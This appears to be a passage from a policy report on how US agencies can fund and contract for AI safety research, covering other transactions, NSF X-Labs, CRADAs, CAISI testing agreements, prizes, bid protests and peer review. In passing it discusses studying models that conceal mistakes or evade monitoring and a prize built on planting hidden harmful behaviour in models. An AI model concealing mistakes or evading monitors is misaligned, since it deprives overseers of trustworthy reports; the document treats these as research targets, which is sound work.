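These follow-on awards can be very large. Microsoft received a ten-year production OT worth up to $21.9 billion to adapt its commercial augmented-reality headset for soldiers under the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System program. The program ran into hardware and software problems, and the Army scaled it back. By April 2025, the Army had committed about $1.4 billion and was planning a new competition for a redesigned headset, according to GAO.

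Congress has since extended this approach to commercial products. An agency can use a "commercial solutions opening" to invite companies to propose commercial solutions to a problem. The winner of a competitive opening can now receive a production award without further competition, and that award can be an OT, according to Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026).

### Speed, and what officials give up for it

The main attraction of an OT is that both sides can negotiate intellectual property, payment and reporting terms from scratch to suit the project. An OT can also be faster. Space Force officials told GAO that one prototype OT cut about two to three months from a selection process they had expected to take five, partly because companies gave oral presentations.

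For safety research, the freedom to negotiate could matter more than the time saved. An agency could ask for terms that standard clauses don't provide, such as supervised access to a model's weights, the right to publish unwelcome results or computing time for outside researchers. A lab might agree more readily if it could help write the terms protecting its trade secrets. But a lab can also use this freedom to keep broad rights in the results, and its lawyers will usually know more about its models than the government's lawyers do. In a procurement contract, the government's negotiator can at least point to clauses that the regulation requires.

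Audit rights are also weaker. A prototype agreement worth more than $5 million must generally let GAO examine all participants' records. The requirement doesn't cover a company that gave no government body audit access under another agreement in the previous year. If a company's only recent government agreements were OTs or cooperative agreements, GAO can examine only the types of records those agreements made available. A lab new to government work may therefore face the least scrutiny on its first large agreement.

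Outsiders may not be able to see what a company proposed. For five years, the Defense Department doesn't have to release proposals for research OTs under the Freedom of Information Act, or business plans and technical information submitted in confidence. This probably covers prototype proposals too, because section 4022 relies on the authority of section 4021. The exemption protects companies' ideas from competitors, but it also prevents academics from checking whether the winning lab proposed to test its own product with methods that would make it look good.

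Prototype OTs are still subject to the law that restricts leaking bid information and bidders' hiring of procurement officials, because Section 4022 treats them as procurements for that purpose. The FAR's rules on organizational conflicts of interest don't apply, though the agency can write similar terms into the agreement.

Program officials have mixed views of OTs. GAO looked at 18 weapons programs that used prototype OTs and found that ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts. Two planned to use the route to production without competition, two planned to rely on prototype OTs alone, and four hadn't decided. Officials said that standard contracts gave them more insight into costs and reduced the risk of overpaying. GAO chose the programs from three weapons portfolios and doesn't claim that they represent all OTs, let alone research on AI. Still, these officials had used both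 instruments, and most of those who had decided chose standard contracts, which have more protections.

### The spending record

GAO found that the Defense Department's obligations through OTs rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. Prototypes accounted for $56.3 billion of the $62.9 billion obligated from 2021 through 2024. For 2025, GovSpend's *Other Transactions (OTs)* gives $17.9 billion for defense and about $0.4 billion for civilian agencies. The article promotes OTs to potential contractors, but its defense figure for 2024 is consistent with GAO's.

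These GAO totals exclude the department's spending through research OTs, the type best suited to open-ended safety research.

It is also hard to find out who did the work. Half of the prototype money went through consortia, which are standing groups of companies, universities and nonprofits. A management organization runs each consortium and pays the members that win projects. GAO checked 2,431 consortium records from 2023 and 2024 and found that 395 listed the management organization as the vendor doing the work. A frontier lab paid through a consortium might therefore not appear in the public record.

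The department can't say how well OTs attract new companies, either. About 94 percent of the money went to agreements reporting significant participation by a nontraditional contractor, but the department doesn't know how much of it those contractors received. It also doesn't reliably track what prototypes lead to. Its report to Congress for 2023 listed 48 standard production contracts that had come from prototype OTs, but GAO found that only seven were standard contracts. Congress gave the department until December 2025 to set up a process for tracking awards to small and nontraditional companies.

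OTs are also harder to find in public sources than contracts and grants. In testimony on spending data, GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring agencies to report OTs to USAspending.gov, the government's main public website for federal awards.

### Civilian agencies

NASA has had OT authority since 1958, and Congress has since given it to the Departments of Energy, Transportation, and Health and Human Services, among others. GAO once counted 11 agencies with the authority, most of which used it sparingly from fiscal 2010 through 2014 (Forrester, 2026, *GAO*). That count is out of date, but civilian agencies still spend little through OTs.

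Each agency's OT authority has its own limits. The Coast Guard can use OTs for basic, applied and advanced research under the U.S. Code's *Research projects; transactions other than contracts and grants*. The Department of Homeland Security had a pilot authority under the U.S. Code's *Research and development projects*, which ran until September 30, 2024 after Congress had extended it several times. The Army Corps of Engineers uses OTs for its civilian work on dams and waterways. In September 2025 it awarded three to study how harmful algae affect its structures, according to GAO's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2026).

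The Department of Energy and NSF are probably the most important civilian agencies with this authority for AI safety research. Both already fund researchers who could do the work. An OT would let them pay for a full-time team with a single goal, which is hard with a normal university grant.

### NSF's X-Labs

NSF began doing this on a large scale in May 2026, when it announced the $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative. NSF wants teams to take a technology from an early concept or prototype to a platform that private investors would pay to develop further. It set up a single "solutions offering", under which it can announce topics one at a time, each with its own call for proposals.

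A team starts in Phase 0 with up to $1.5 million to organize itself and plan the project. Phase 0 lasts nine months according to NSF's *X-Labs Quantum webinar slides*, while the NSF solicitation allows nine to twelve. NSF then decides whether the team moves to Phase 1, which provides $10 million to $50 million a year for two to three years. After a second decision, based on performance, the best teams can receive the same again in Phase 2.

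A team that completed both main phases would receive between $40 million and about $300 million. At the top of that range, five teams would use up the whole $1.5 billion. Projects in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program received about $1 million each.

NSF hasn't specified how many teams it will fund in Phase 0 or how many will advance, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. Phase 0 is due to start in December. Senior staff must work full-time on the project from Phase 1 onward, which would be difficult for most professors and easier for a nonprofit or a company.

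R&D World reports that the first two topics are sensing and imaging instruments, and quantum systems. Neither covers AI safety. NSF promised further topics in areas where American competitiveness is a priority. It could justify one on interpretability by arguing that businesses won't rely on systems they can't understand.

The rules for the quantum topic suggest how NSF might handle such a proposal. They exclude projects that mainly build testbeds or data centers, as well as technologies that already attract substantial private investment. Under the same rules, NSF would presumably turn down a frontier lab that wanted money to train a larger model. It might fund a team building tools to inspect models from any developer, since companies have less reason to pay for tools that also help their rivals. The goal of attracting private investors could still work against safety research, because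 some of the most useful results, such as proof that a popular monitoring method fails, would never become a product.

### Working together without federal money

Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together, and the government pays the partner nothing. Congress authorized these agreements in 1986, under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, to help companies use federal research. Both sides can contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, and the partner can also contribute money.

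The statutory definition of a CRADA bars the agency from giving the company cash. It also excludes procurement contracts and cooperative agreements, so an agency can't use a CRADA to buy a company's services while avoiding the rules on purchases. A company can, however, pay for a federal laboratory's share of the work, including the time of federal scientists who study the company's own product.

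A national laboratory and a frontier AI company might want to test whether a new model could help someone design a nuclear weapon. The company would provide the model and a few engineers, and the laboratory would provide weapons scientists and secure computers. They could start without a competition because the laboratory isn't buying anything. Under the statute, laboratories must give special consideration to small businesses and preference to companies that will manufacture in the United States, but neither would matter much here.

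The laboratory can't disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that the partner provides. For up to five years, it can also withhold results the project itself produces, if they would have been confidential had they come from the partner. Withholding these results is optional, so in the nuclear example the two sides would need to agree in advance whether the public could learn that the model had failed the test, or only that a test had taken place.

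The partner also has the right to an exclusive license, in an agreed field, to inventions that federal employees make in the project, though the government keeps a license for its own use. A frontier lab could gain a better safety filter, designed partly by government scientists, that its competitors might have no right to use.

Congress saw that working this closely with companies could create conflicts of interest. Agencies that use CRADAs must review their standards of conduct to make sure they cover the likely conflicts, such as a former employee negotiating an agreement with their old agency. This helps with conflicts involving individual employees but doesn't address a laboratory's growing dependence on one company for access to models.

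NIST used CRADAs for the AI safety consortium it launched in February 2024. More than 200 organizations joined, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, along with universities and nonprofits. With so many members, no single company could easily control the agenda, but companies were also unlikely to share their most sensitive information with the group.

### CAISI's testing agreements

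NIST made separate agreements with individual developers to get access to unreleased models. CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, announced the first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST described each one in the announcement as a memorandum of understanding. The agreements gave the center access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks.

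On May 5, 2026, the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's release, reprinted as OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes agreements for evaluations before deployment and "targeted research" on capabilities and security. The government can also test models after release. Developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

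Testers learn much more from versions of a model without safeguards. If a normal commercial model refuses every question about building a weapon, testers learn only that the refusals worked that day. They don't learn what information the model could give someone who later found a way around the refusals. Testers can measure this directly when the safeguards are removed, but only the developer can provide such a version of a closed model.

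These arrangements look somewhat like CRADAs, since the company contributes a model and the government contributes expert staff. But a memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties intend to do without creating duties a court would enforce. It doesn't automatically bring the CRADA statute's protections for data, so a company would have to rely on other laws that protect confidential business information. The government also might have no remedy if a developer delivered a model only two days before release or stopped delivering models altogether.

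The center also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Chris Fall, then the center's new director, said in a statement that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential" to understanding frontier AI. The center has a real form of independence because it decides how to run its tests and what to conclude. But it needs the developers to keep cooperating, and the Commerce Department has made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. An official who must stay on good terms with five companies may find it harder to publish a damaging result about one of them.

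### Prizes and the AI Cyber Challenge

With a prize, an agency pays for a result without choosing in advance who will produce it. Section 4025 of title 10 of the U.S. Code authorizes the Secretary of Defense to award prizes for outstanding achievements in research and prototype development. The prize can be cash, a procurement contract or another agreement.

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a prize competition that ran from 2023 to 2025, teams built systems that used AI to find and repair security flaws in open-source software, which much of the world's infrastructure depends on. The systems had to work without human help. DARPA planted flaws in real programs so that it could count how many each system found and check whether its repairs worked.

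The prizes totaled $29.5 million. DARPA first gave seven small businesses $1 million each so they could afford to compete. Seven teams won $2 million each in the semifinal in August 2024. In the final a year later, Team Atlanta, led by Georgia Tech, won $4 million, and the security companies Trail of Bits and Theori won $3 million and $1.5 million respectively.

By DARPA's count, the finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA hadn't planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. DARPA arranged for the seven finalists to release their systems as open-source software.

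Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the challenge, and AI companies donated credits for the teams to run commercial models. The donations gave university groups and small companies access they might not have been able to afford. They also gave the teams a reason to build on the donors' models, and a good result publicized those models. The risk of bias was small because the donors weren't being judged, and a planted flaw is either found or missed regardless of who paid for the computing. The risk would be much larger in a contest to find weaknesses in the donors' own models, especially if a donor could limit what the teams tried or withdraw its credits.

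The challenge used AI to make other software safer, so most of it wasn't AI safety research. But an agency could use the same design for AI safety by training several open models, planting a hidden harmful behavior in some of them, and rewarding the team that identified those models most accurately. Universities, nonprofits and frontier labs could all enter, and nobody would need to trust an entrant's account of its own work.

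A method can win a safety prize by detecting the kind of behavior that people plant and still miss behavior that arises by itself during training. DARPA could partly check for the equivalent problem because the systems also found real flaws, which programmers could confirm in the code. Researchers have no comparably reliable way to confirm that a model is deceptive, so a safety prize would measure progress on planted cases much better than on the cases that arise during training, which matter most.

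## Market research and competition when few firms can do the work

An agency that offers a prize can open the contest to anyone because it pays only for a result. When it has to choose a performer in advance, it usually has to find out who could do the work and then let them compete for it. Both steps are awkward in AI safety research because the model to be studied may belong to a single company.

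### Finding out who can do the work

Market research means collecting and analyzing information about what suppliers can provide to meet an agency's needs. It comes before a solicitation, the document in which an agency asks for offers. The government can create a contract by accepting an offer, but not by accepting a company's answer to a market research question, and that answer doesn't bind the company.

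Under the rewritten FAR, an agency must do market research before it drafts a new statement of what it needs, and before it asks for offers or places an order above the "simplified acquisition threshold", currently $350,000. The text, available as the Department of Energy's *Part 10*, lets the agency choose its method. Officials can't ask companies for more than the minimum information necessary or give particular firms an unfair competitive advantage, and they must document the results.

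Officials must buy commercial products and services whenever practicable. They must first check what is already on a governmentwide contract, then consider whether they could change the requirement so that an existing contract would meet it, and only then look elsewhere. This works well for laptops, but in safety research it could push an official toward a lab's off-the-shelf testing service when the agency needs an experiment that nobody has tried. The September proposals would increase that pressure. According to *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, agencies would first have to use certain designated contracts, and a senior contracting official would have to approve any exception.

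Very little of the old Part 10 survived the rewrite, as JD Supra's *Ongoing FAR Overhaul Market Research* (2025) points out. Officials used to have a list of techniques and issues to consider, but they can now choose their own, such as a panel of experts, according to Washington Technology's *Rewrite of market research rules aims to give agencies more flexibility* (2025). The June 2026 proposals would move market research into the FAR's part on planning purchases and encourage officials to publish draft solicitations for comment, as Wiley explains in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

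Agencies mostly use three tools for market research. In a request for information (RFI), which AI Forge used, an agency describes a problem and invites anyone to explain how they would approach it, what it might cost and what could go wrong. In a sources-sought notice, which is narrower, the agency describes work it expects to buy and asks who could do it, often to learn whether enough small businesses could do the work to reserve the contract for them. At an industry day, officials brief possible bidders and answer questions, as DARPA did for SABER. At a "reverse" industry day, the companies brief the officials.

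A firm that responds to any of these can shape the later requirement, even if it only means to help. Suppose an agency asks how to test whether AI agents evade monitoring, and a frontier lab replies that testers should record the model's internal activity while it runs on the hardware that customers use. This is good technical advice, but only a frontier lab can do this with its own model. An official who copies the advice into the solicitation unintentionally excludes every university.

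The conflict-of-interest rules restrict firms that the government pays to write specifications, but a firm can generally answer a request for information and still bid. Forbidding this would be strange, because the people who know most about a subject are often the people who could do the work. The bigger problem is probably that academics are less likely to respond, since labs employ staff to follow federal notices and professors get no credit from their universities for spending a week on one. Officials can partly correct for this by calling academics directly and by asking every respondent which of its suggestions are essential and which are just convenient.

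### What each instrument requires

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 makes full and open competition the normal rule for procurement contracts, and the rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) can't change that. Weaker competition requirements apply to other funding instruments, and unsuccessful applicants have fewer places to challenge a decision.

| | Duty to compete | How the agency meets it | Who can challenge the award |
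|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | Full and open competition, with listed exceptions | It publishes a solicitation that any responsible source may answer | A bidder or likely bidder, at the agency, GAO or the Court of Federal Claims |
| Contract under a broad agency announcement | The same act, which treats this method as competitive | It publishes a general call and has peers or scientists review the proposals | The same parties, though judges and GAO rarely second-guess scientific opinions |
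| Grant or cooperative agreement | Federal law encourages competition; 2 CFR 200 generally requires merit review | It publishes a funding notice and reviews the applications | No GAO protest; an applicant can use any agency appeal or try to sue in a federal district court |
| Prototype OT | Competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable" | It usually publishes an open call or sends one to the members of a consortium | GAO, but only on whether the agency may use an OT; the Court of Federal Claims in some cases |

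A challenge to a procurement contract is a "bid protest". GAO normally has to decide one within 100 days, and a prompt protest usually stops work on the contract in the meantime. The protester must be an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest, so a university that wanted to compete could bring one, but a watchdog group that thinks an agency has favored a lab can't.

A protester who objects to the terms of a solicitation usually has to do so before bidding closes, according to a review of protest law by the federal health research agency ARPA-H (2025). A research group that sees a requirement it can't meet, such as possession of a closed model's weights, therefore can't submit a proposal, lose, and then protest the requirement.

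Protests are a weaker check on awards made under broad agency announcements. A losing applicant can seldom show that it would have won under a better ranking, because the proposals differ so much and the agency may have had money for only three out of forty. Grant applicants have even less recourse. They might persuade a judge that an agency ignored its own rules, but a judge won't decide which theory of deception in language models deserves funding.

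### Protests against other transactions

GAO won't review an ordinary complaint about who won an OT, because an OT isn't a procurement contract. PubKGroup's *You May Think You Have a Moral Obligation to Protest OTA Award* describes a company that felt morally obliged to file a protest, though it admitted GAO might have no power to hear it, and GAO didn't. GAO will consider a timely claim that the agency had no right to use an OT. In 2018 it upheld such a protest from Oracle against a cloud-computing production deal that grew out of a prototype, because the original agreement hadn't provided for production and the contractor hadn't finished the prototype. Congress has since relaxed the requirement that the original agreement provide for production.

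For a while, a losing company could have trouble finding a forum to hear its protest. In 2019 the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most contract disputes with the government, refused to hear SpaceX's protest against Air Force rocket-development OTs and sent the case to a district court in California. GAO turned away MD Helicopters' protest over an Army helicopter program in 2019, and a district court in Arizona did the same in 2020, reasoning that such cases belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

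The Court of Federal Claims has since become more willing to hear these cases. By statute, it can hear objections to a solicitation, to an award, or to a violation of law "in connection with a procurement or a proposed procurement". The dispute is mostly over that last phrase. In *Hydraulics International v. United States* (2022), the Army used an OT to develop upgraded ground power units for helicopters. According to PubKGroup, the court accepted the case because the project was part of how the Army was deciding what to buy.

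The broadest ruling came in February 2025, after Raytheon challenged its exclusion from a missile-defense prototype program. The disputed award was worth $648.5 million (Blank Rome, *Claims Court Breathes Life into Another Path to Protest OTAs*, 2025). Judge Armando Bonilla of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims declared his court the "de facto forum" for protests against the Defense Department's other transaction agreements (OTs), but said there might be limited exceptions. He based this on the agreement's purpose, which was to give the government products or services for its direct benefit (Holland & Knight, 2025).

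Four months later, the same court took a narrower view in *Telesto Group v. United States*. *Other Transaction Authority* (Williams and Levasseur, 2025) describes the court's approach as a "principal purpose" test, which resembles the test for choosing between a contract and a grant. Law360's *Measuring The Scope Of COFC's Telesto Bid Protest Ruling* (2025) calls the decision more restrictive than several recent ones. The appeals court had not settled the question by then. In May 2026, an introduction to McCarty's *Seeking Connection to a Procurement or Proposed Procurement* (2026) still called this area a "legal gray zone".

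If an agency uses an OT to build a monitor it plans to buy for every office, a judge will probably hear a rival's complaint. If the agency uses a research OT to study deception in general, with no purchase planned, a rival has a much weaker argument that any procurement exists. This is a little perverse for safety research, because universities would find it hardest to challenge an award to a lab for open-ended work, which they are best placed to do.

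### When an agency may buy from a single source

The Competition in Contracting Act lists the circumstances in which an agency may skip full and open competition. The usual one is that only one responsible source exists and nothing else will meet the agency's need. Others include unusual urgency, national security and a separate statute that authorizes the award.

Two other provisions let an agency fund research without competition. The first applies to an unsolicited proposal that offers a unique and innovative idea, or a unique capability, that the government doesn't already have access to. The second applies to contracts that maintain an essential research capability at a university, another nonprofit or a federally funded research center. An agency worried that all the expertise in interpretability was moving to the labs could use the second provision to support an independent group.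 A frontier lab organized as an ordinary company couldn't qualify under it.

Above the simplified threshold, the contracting officer has to justify the decision in writing, get approval and normally publish the justification. Under the act, an agency can't use its failure to plan ahead or its concern about losing funds as a reason to buy from one source.

Who must approve a single-source contract depends on the agency and the amount. Under the June proposals, a contracting officer could approve one alone for up to $10 million at the Defense Department, NASA or the Coast Guard, and up to $900,000 elsewhere. An officer at DARPA could therefore award $9 million to a frontier lab without a superior's approval, while an officer at NIST would need that approval to award $1 million. Most safety research awards are under $10 million, so the higher limit would cover nearly all of them at the Defense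 Department.

Below the threshold, the standard is looser. The officer only has to decide that one source is reasonably available, and the paperwork is brief.

### A study of one closed model

Suppose an agency uses a commercial model to write software and wants to know whether the model's internal activity differs when it conceals a mistake. Only the developer has the weights. The agency has $5 million for the work. It needs a procurement contract because it plans to use the answer to decide which tasks to give the model.

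An official might write the obvious requirement, that "the contractor shall have access to the weights of model X." Twelve universities reply to the sources-sought notice that they don't have the weights, and the developer replies that it does. Only one company then appears able to do the job, so the official writes an honest justification for a single-source award. But the market research showed only who met the requirement as worded, and the agency never learns whether any of the universities had a better method.

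The official should instead start with what the agency wants to know, which is how reliably someone could detect concealed mistakes in model X's code. Answering this takes access to the model's internals and people who can design experiments and interpret the results. Only the developer can provide the access, but academics also have the expertise, since they have practiced these methods on open models for years.

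| Wording of the requirement | Who could bid |
|---|---|
| The contractor has access to the weights of model X | The developer |
| The contractor has inspected the internals of models as large as model X | A handful of frontier labs |
| The contractor proposes a method and will receive access to model X through the agency | Universities, nonprofits, security companies and labs |

The agency can then send out a request for information (RFI) with separate questions for the developer and for researchers. It would ask the developer whether outsiders could run experiments on its computers, what activity they could record, and how much this would cost. It would ask researchers for the least access they need, since some might need to alter the model's internal activity while others could work from recordings. The answers would help the agency avoid paying for access that nobody needs.

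Next, the agency buys access from the developer without competition, for, say, $1 million. It can justify this easily because the purchase now covers only what the developer alone can supply. The developer could keep the weights on its own machines, run the researchers' code and return the results. The agency would have to insist that every team get the same access, that a frozen copy of the model stay available until the work ends, and that the developer have no veto over publication. It should also check the price against the going rate for computing and engineers' time.

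The remaining $4 million funds the analysis through a broad agency announcement. Four teams might each receive $1 million to try different methods, and the agency could compare their results on the same planted mistakes. The developer could also apply. If that would discourage all the other teams, the agency might be able to exclude it. The Competition in Contracting Act lets an agency exclude a particular source in limited circumstances, including to maintain a research capability at a nonprofit when doing so serves national defense.

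All of this depends on the developer agreeing to sell access. It might refuse, because recordings of the model's internal activity can reveal how the model works, which would be valuable to rivals. The agency will have the most leverage before it buys the model for its programmers, when it can make research access a condition of the sale. If it has already bought the model, its options are worse. It could fund the teams to develop their methods on open models and ask the developer to run only the best method on model X, or it could pay the developer to do the whole study and have outsiders check a sample.

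A single-source award for all the work can still be justified. If the study requires retraining the model from scratch, or the agency needs an answer two weeks before a release, separating the work might take too long to be worthwhile. An official should be able to show which of these applies. It isn't enough to show that only the developer has the model, because that is true of every closed model.

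### Chatbots for a dollar

The Office of Management and Budget's main guidance on buying AI is memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). The first of its three themes is a competitive American AI market. It directs agencies to consider, before signing a contract, where they buy, whether they can move their data elsewhere, and whether systems from different vendors will work together, so that they avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor".

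Four months later, frontier labs began offering agencies their chatbots for almost nothing through OneGov, a program in which the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates with technology companies on behalf of the whole government. The first offers are now ending. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* covers OpenAI's new terms, Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) covers Anthropic's, and Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026) covers Google's.

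| Company | First offer | Terms afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency, until September 30, 2026 | Half the usual price for usage, through 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1, until October 31, 2026 | 40 percent off the usual price for usage, with no minimum purchase |
| Google | $0.47 per agency, originally for one year | The same price until February 28, 2027 |

Critics worry that agencies will become too dependent on these products to leave when the price rises. Staff get used to one chatbot and programmers connect other software to it, so after a year switching costs much more than a dollar. A GSA official has said that prices will "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. Small companies and nonprofits also can't afford to give away their products for a year to win a customer.

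GSA replies that the offers save money and let agencies experiment. Laura Stanton, who runs its purchasing service, said agencies wanted to try the technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition", according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. There is also a good argument for negotiating once for all agencies. In FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, Patrick Newbold, chief information officer of the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency, asked whether anyone would prefer fifty agencies negotiating separately for similar services.

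By late October, GSA claimed savings of about $1.6 billion from the AI agreements, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026). The September figure was $1.4 billion for about 3.5 million employees, or $400 each. Agencies probably would not otherwise have spent that much on a chatbot for every employee, since many may hardly use it. If GSA measured savings against the list price, the real savings are smaller, though they still exist. Competition among several companies for the same users should also limit how far any of them can raise its price.

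A purchase by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shows how this dependence can work. In October 2026, with Anthropic's $1 offer about to end, HHS announced that it would buy Claude without competition. It needed chat, drafting, summarizing and data analysis, which several companies sell. But in its notice, quoted in FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, HHS called the capability "specific to one provider" because Claude belongs to Anthropic. HHS made the same mistake as in the model X case, with less excuse, because it wanted a chatbot, not a study of Claude.

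HHS said the award was a six-month bridge to keep the service running until it could hold a competition for longer contracts with several vendors. Tillipman, the procurement scholar, said in FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions* that this weakened the department's case. The end date of the $1 offer was public, and GSA had already extended the offer by a month, so HHS had time to prepare. David Timm, a lawyer who handles contract disputes, pointed out in the same article that HHS had managed without Claude earlier in the year, when the president banned Anthropic's products across the government. A judge has since blocked the ban.

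The contract is probably worth less than $350,000, because HHS cited its authority for purchases below the simplified acquisition threshold. Timm also doubted that OpenAI or Google would bother to protest if they were already selling to the department. The department's dependence on Claude also has limits, since the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, began moving its own chatbot from Claude to Gemini during the ban.

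I think the larger risk for safety research is indirect. An agency that relies on one chatbot has a good reason to study it, but by then it has lost most of its leverage to negotiate for research access. GSA could ask for that access on behalf of the whole government each time it renews an offer.

### When competitors do research together

Frontier labs could also do safety research jointly, for example by pooling prompts that get past their models' refusals or building a common test for concealed mistakes. But competitors who cooperate have to worry about antitrust law, and a lab's lawyers may advise against even a harmless project because a successful private plaintiff can normally collect three times its losses.

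The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces this risk. Congress passed the original version in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. Under the act, a court must weigh a joint research venture's actual effects on competition, including competition in research, rather than treat the venture as automatically illegal. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual losses, plus interest and costs. The government publishes a notice that identifies the partners and describes the venture's aims.

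The act protects research, testing and the exchange of research results, but not competitors who share prices, costs or marketing plans beyond what the project reasonably requires, or who agree to limit their sales outside the venture. Three labs could therefore jointly build a test for dangerous capabilities with little antitrust risk. If they also agreed not to release a model until it passed the test, the act probably wouldn't cover that part of the agreement, because they would be restricting their own sales.

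## Peer review, program managers and personal conflicts of interest

Competition for research money depends on the judgment of the people who review proposals, and many people qualified to judge an interpretability proposal work for a frontier lab, receive money from one or write papers with its staff. NSF mostly asks outside scientists for advice, while DARPA relies on a program manager and other government reviewers, so the two agencies have to check different people for conflicts of interest.

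### A proposal at NSF

Suppose the university group that wants to study how language models represent deception applies to NSF for $1 million. In slides for applicants, NSF allows 90 days to prepare a proposal, six months to reach a decision and 30 days to process the award. A program officer, who is a scientist on NSF's staff, first checks that the proposal follows the rules. Since December 2025, the officer can also return a proposal without review if it has too little detail to judge.

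The officer then looks for reviewers. Applicants to NSF can suggest reviewers and name people they would rather avoid, but the officer decides. The deception group might ask NSF not to show its proposal to a lab that is building a rival detector. Reviewers promise to keep proposals confidential, but they will still remember good ideas they read.

NSF's two review criteria are "intellectual merit", the project's potential to advance knowledge, and "broader impacts", its potential to benefit society. For intellectual merit, a reviewer might ask whether the experiment could distinguish deception from fiction, and for broader impacts, whether an outside tester could use the method on a model that people rely on.

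The case for a safety project often rests on its broader impacts, the second of NSF's merit criteria, which staff find harder to assess than intellectual merit. The National Science Board's *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026) describes a survey of a couple of hundred NSF staff in which 61 percent gave more weight to intellectual merit and about a third weighted the two equally. Nearly all said it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, but little more than half said the same of broader impacts. A proposal with a clever method and no obvious use may therefore do better than one with a routine method that would make deployed models safer. The Board, which sets NSF's policies, wants to rename the second criterion "Societal Benefits" and explain it better.

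NSF reviewers rate each proposal on a scale from poor to excellent and give their reasons. They may work separately, meet as a panel, or do both. A panel discusses the proposals and sorts them into groups, such as those NSF should fund if it has the money. According to NSF's *Merit Review*, the reviews and panel discussions are advice for the program officer, who recommends an award or a rejection to the division director. If the director agrees to an award, a grants officer checks the finances and makes the award.

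The program officer can pass over a highly rated proposal because NSF already supports two like it, or choose a riskier one that divided the panel. Applicants later receive the reviews without the reviewers' names. Anonymity lets an academic criticize a famous colleague, or a company that might hire her, but it prevents outsiders from checking the reviewers for conflicts.

### The program manager at DARPA

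At DARPA, the most important choice comes before anyone writes a proposal, when a program manager decides that a problem is worth tens of millions of dollars and may be solvable. The manager then has to persuade the agency's leaders. DARPA still uses a list of questions from George Heilmeier, its director in the 1970s, including how people approach the problem today, what is new about the proposed approach, who would care if it worked, and how to check progress.

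DARPA based SABER on the view that earlier researchers had made attacks on AI too easy. A team that wanted to look for deception in chatbots had nothing to apply for, however good its idea.

At DARPA, government reviewers score proposals against the criteria in the announcement. Contractors may handle the paperwork or give technical advice under nondisclosure agreements, but the agency doesn't normally rely on professors who could be competing for the same money. This keeps many outside interests out of the selection, but it also gives a lot of influence to the program manager, who often came from a company or a university a few years earlier and will soon go back.

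If a program manager came to believe at a frontier lab that monitoring a model's written reasoning is the promising approach, DARPA may end up with a program on it. The reviewers will then pick the best proposals for that approach without asking whether a different one deserved the money. AI Forge deliberately invites companies' views when a program's approach is being chosen.

There is some evidence that giving program managers discretion works. Goldstein and Kearney, in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied ARPA-E, an Energy Department agency modeled on DARPA. Its program directors often passed over proposals with better average scores and favored ones on which reviewers disagreed. In the short run, the lower-scored projects they chose did about as well as the others. This evidence may not apply to alignment research, because it is harder to tell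 whether an alignment idea works than whether a battery holds its charge. A program manager could back a bad idea for years without finding out.

### Fewer reviewers

NSF has cut back its outside review since late 2025. NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a memo to staff dated December 1, lowered the minimum number of reviews per proposal from three to two. A 43-day government shutdown had left a large backlog, and NSF had fewer staff to clear it. Cobb (2026), in *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*, reports that in February 2026 NSF had 65 percent of the staff it had a year earlier.

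NSF program officers can now recommend an award without panel discussion if the individual reviews support it. Panelists can no longer insist on discussing a proposal that the officer has set aside. NSF also told staff to keep most panel summaries to five sentences, so applicants may learn little about why the panel disagreed.

In "rare circumstances", an NSF employee with the right expertise and no conflict of interest can write one of the two reviews. That employee can be the program officer in charge of the proposal, who would then act on both reviews after writing one of them. McKenzie (2026) pointed out in *FYI science policy briefs* that only one reviewer would have to come from outside NSF. The public version of the policy is looser. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) introduces the change as allowing one internal review,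 but the sentence it adds to the rules doesn't limit internal reviews to one.

For most proposals, using fewer reviewers probably saves time and does little harm, because a clearly weak proposal doesn't need a third opinion. The change matters more in a small field with many ties to industry, because one biased reviewer out of two can determine whether a proposal succeeds, while one out of five can only slightly shift the result.

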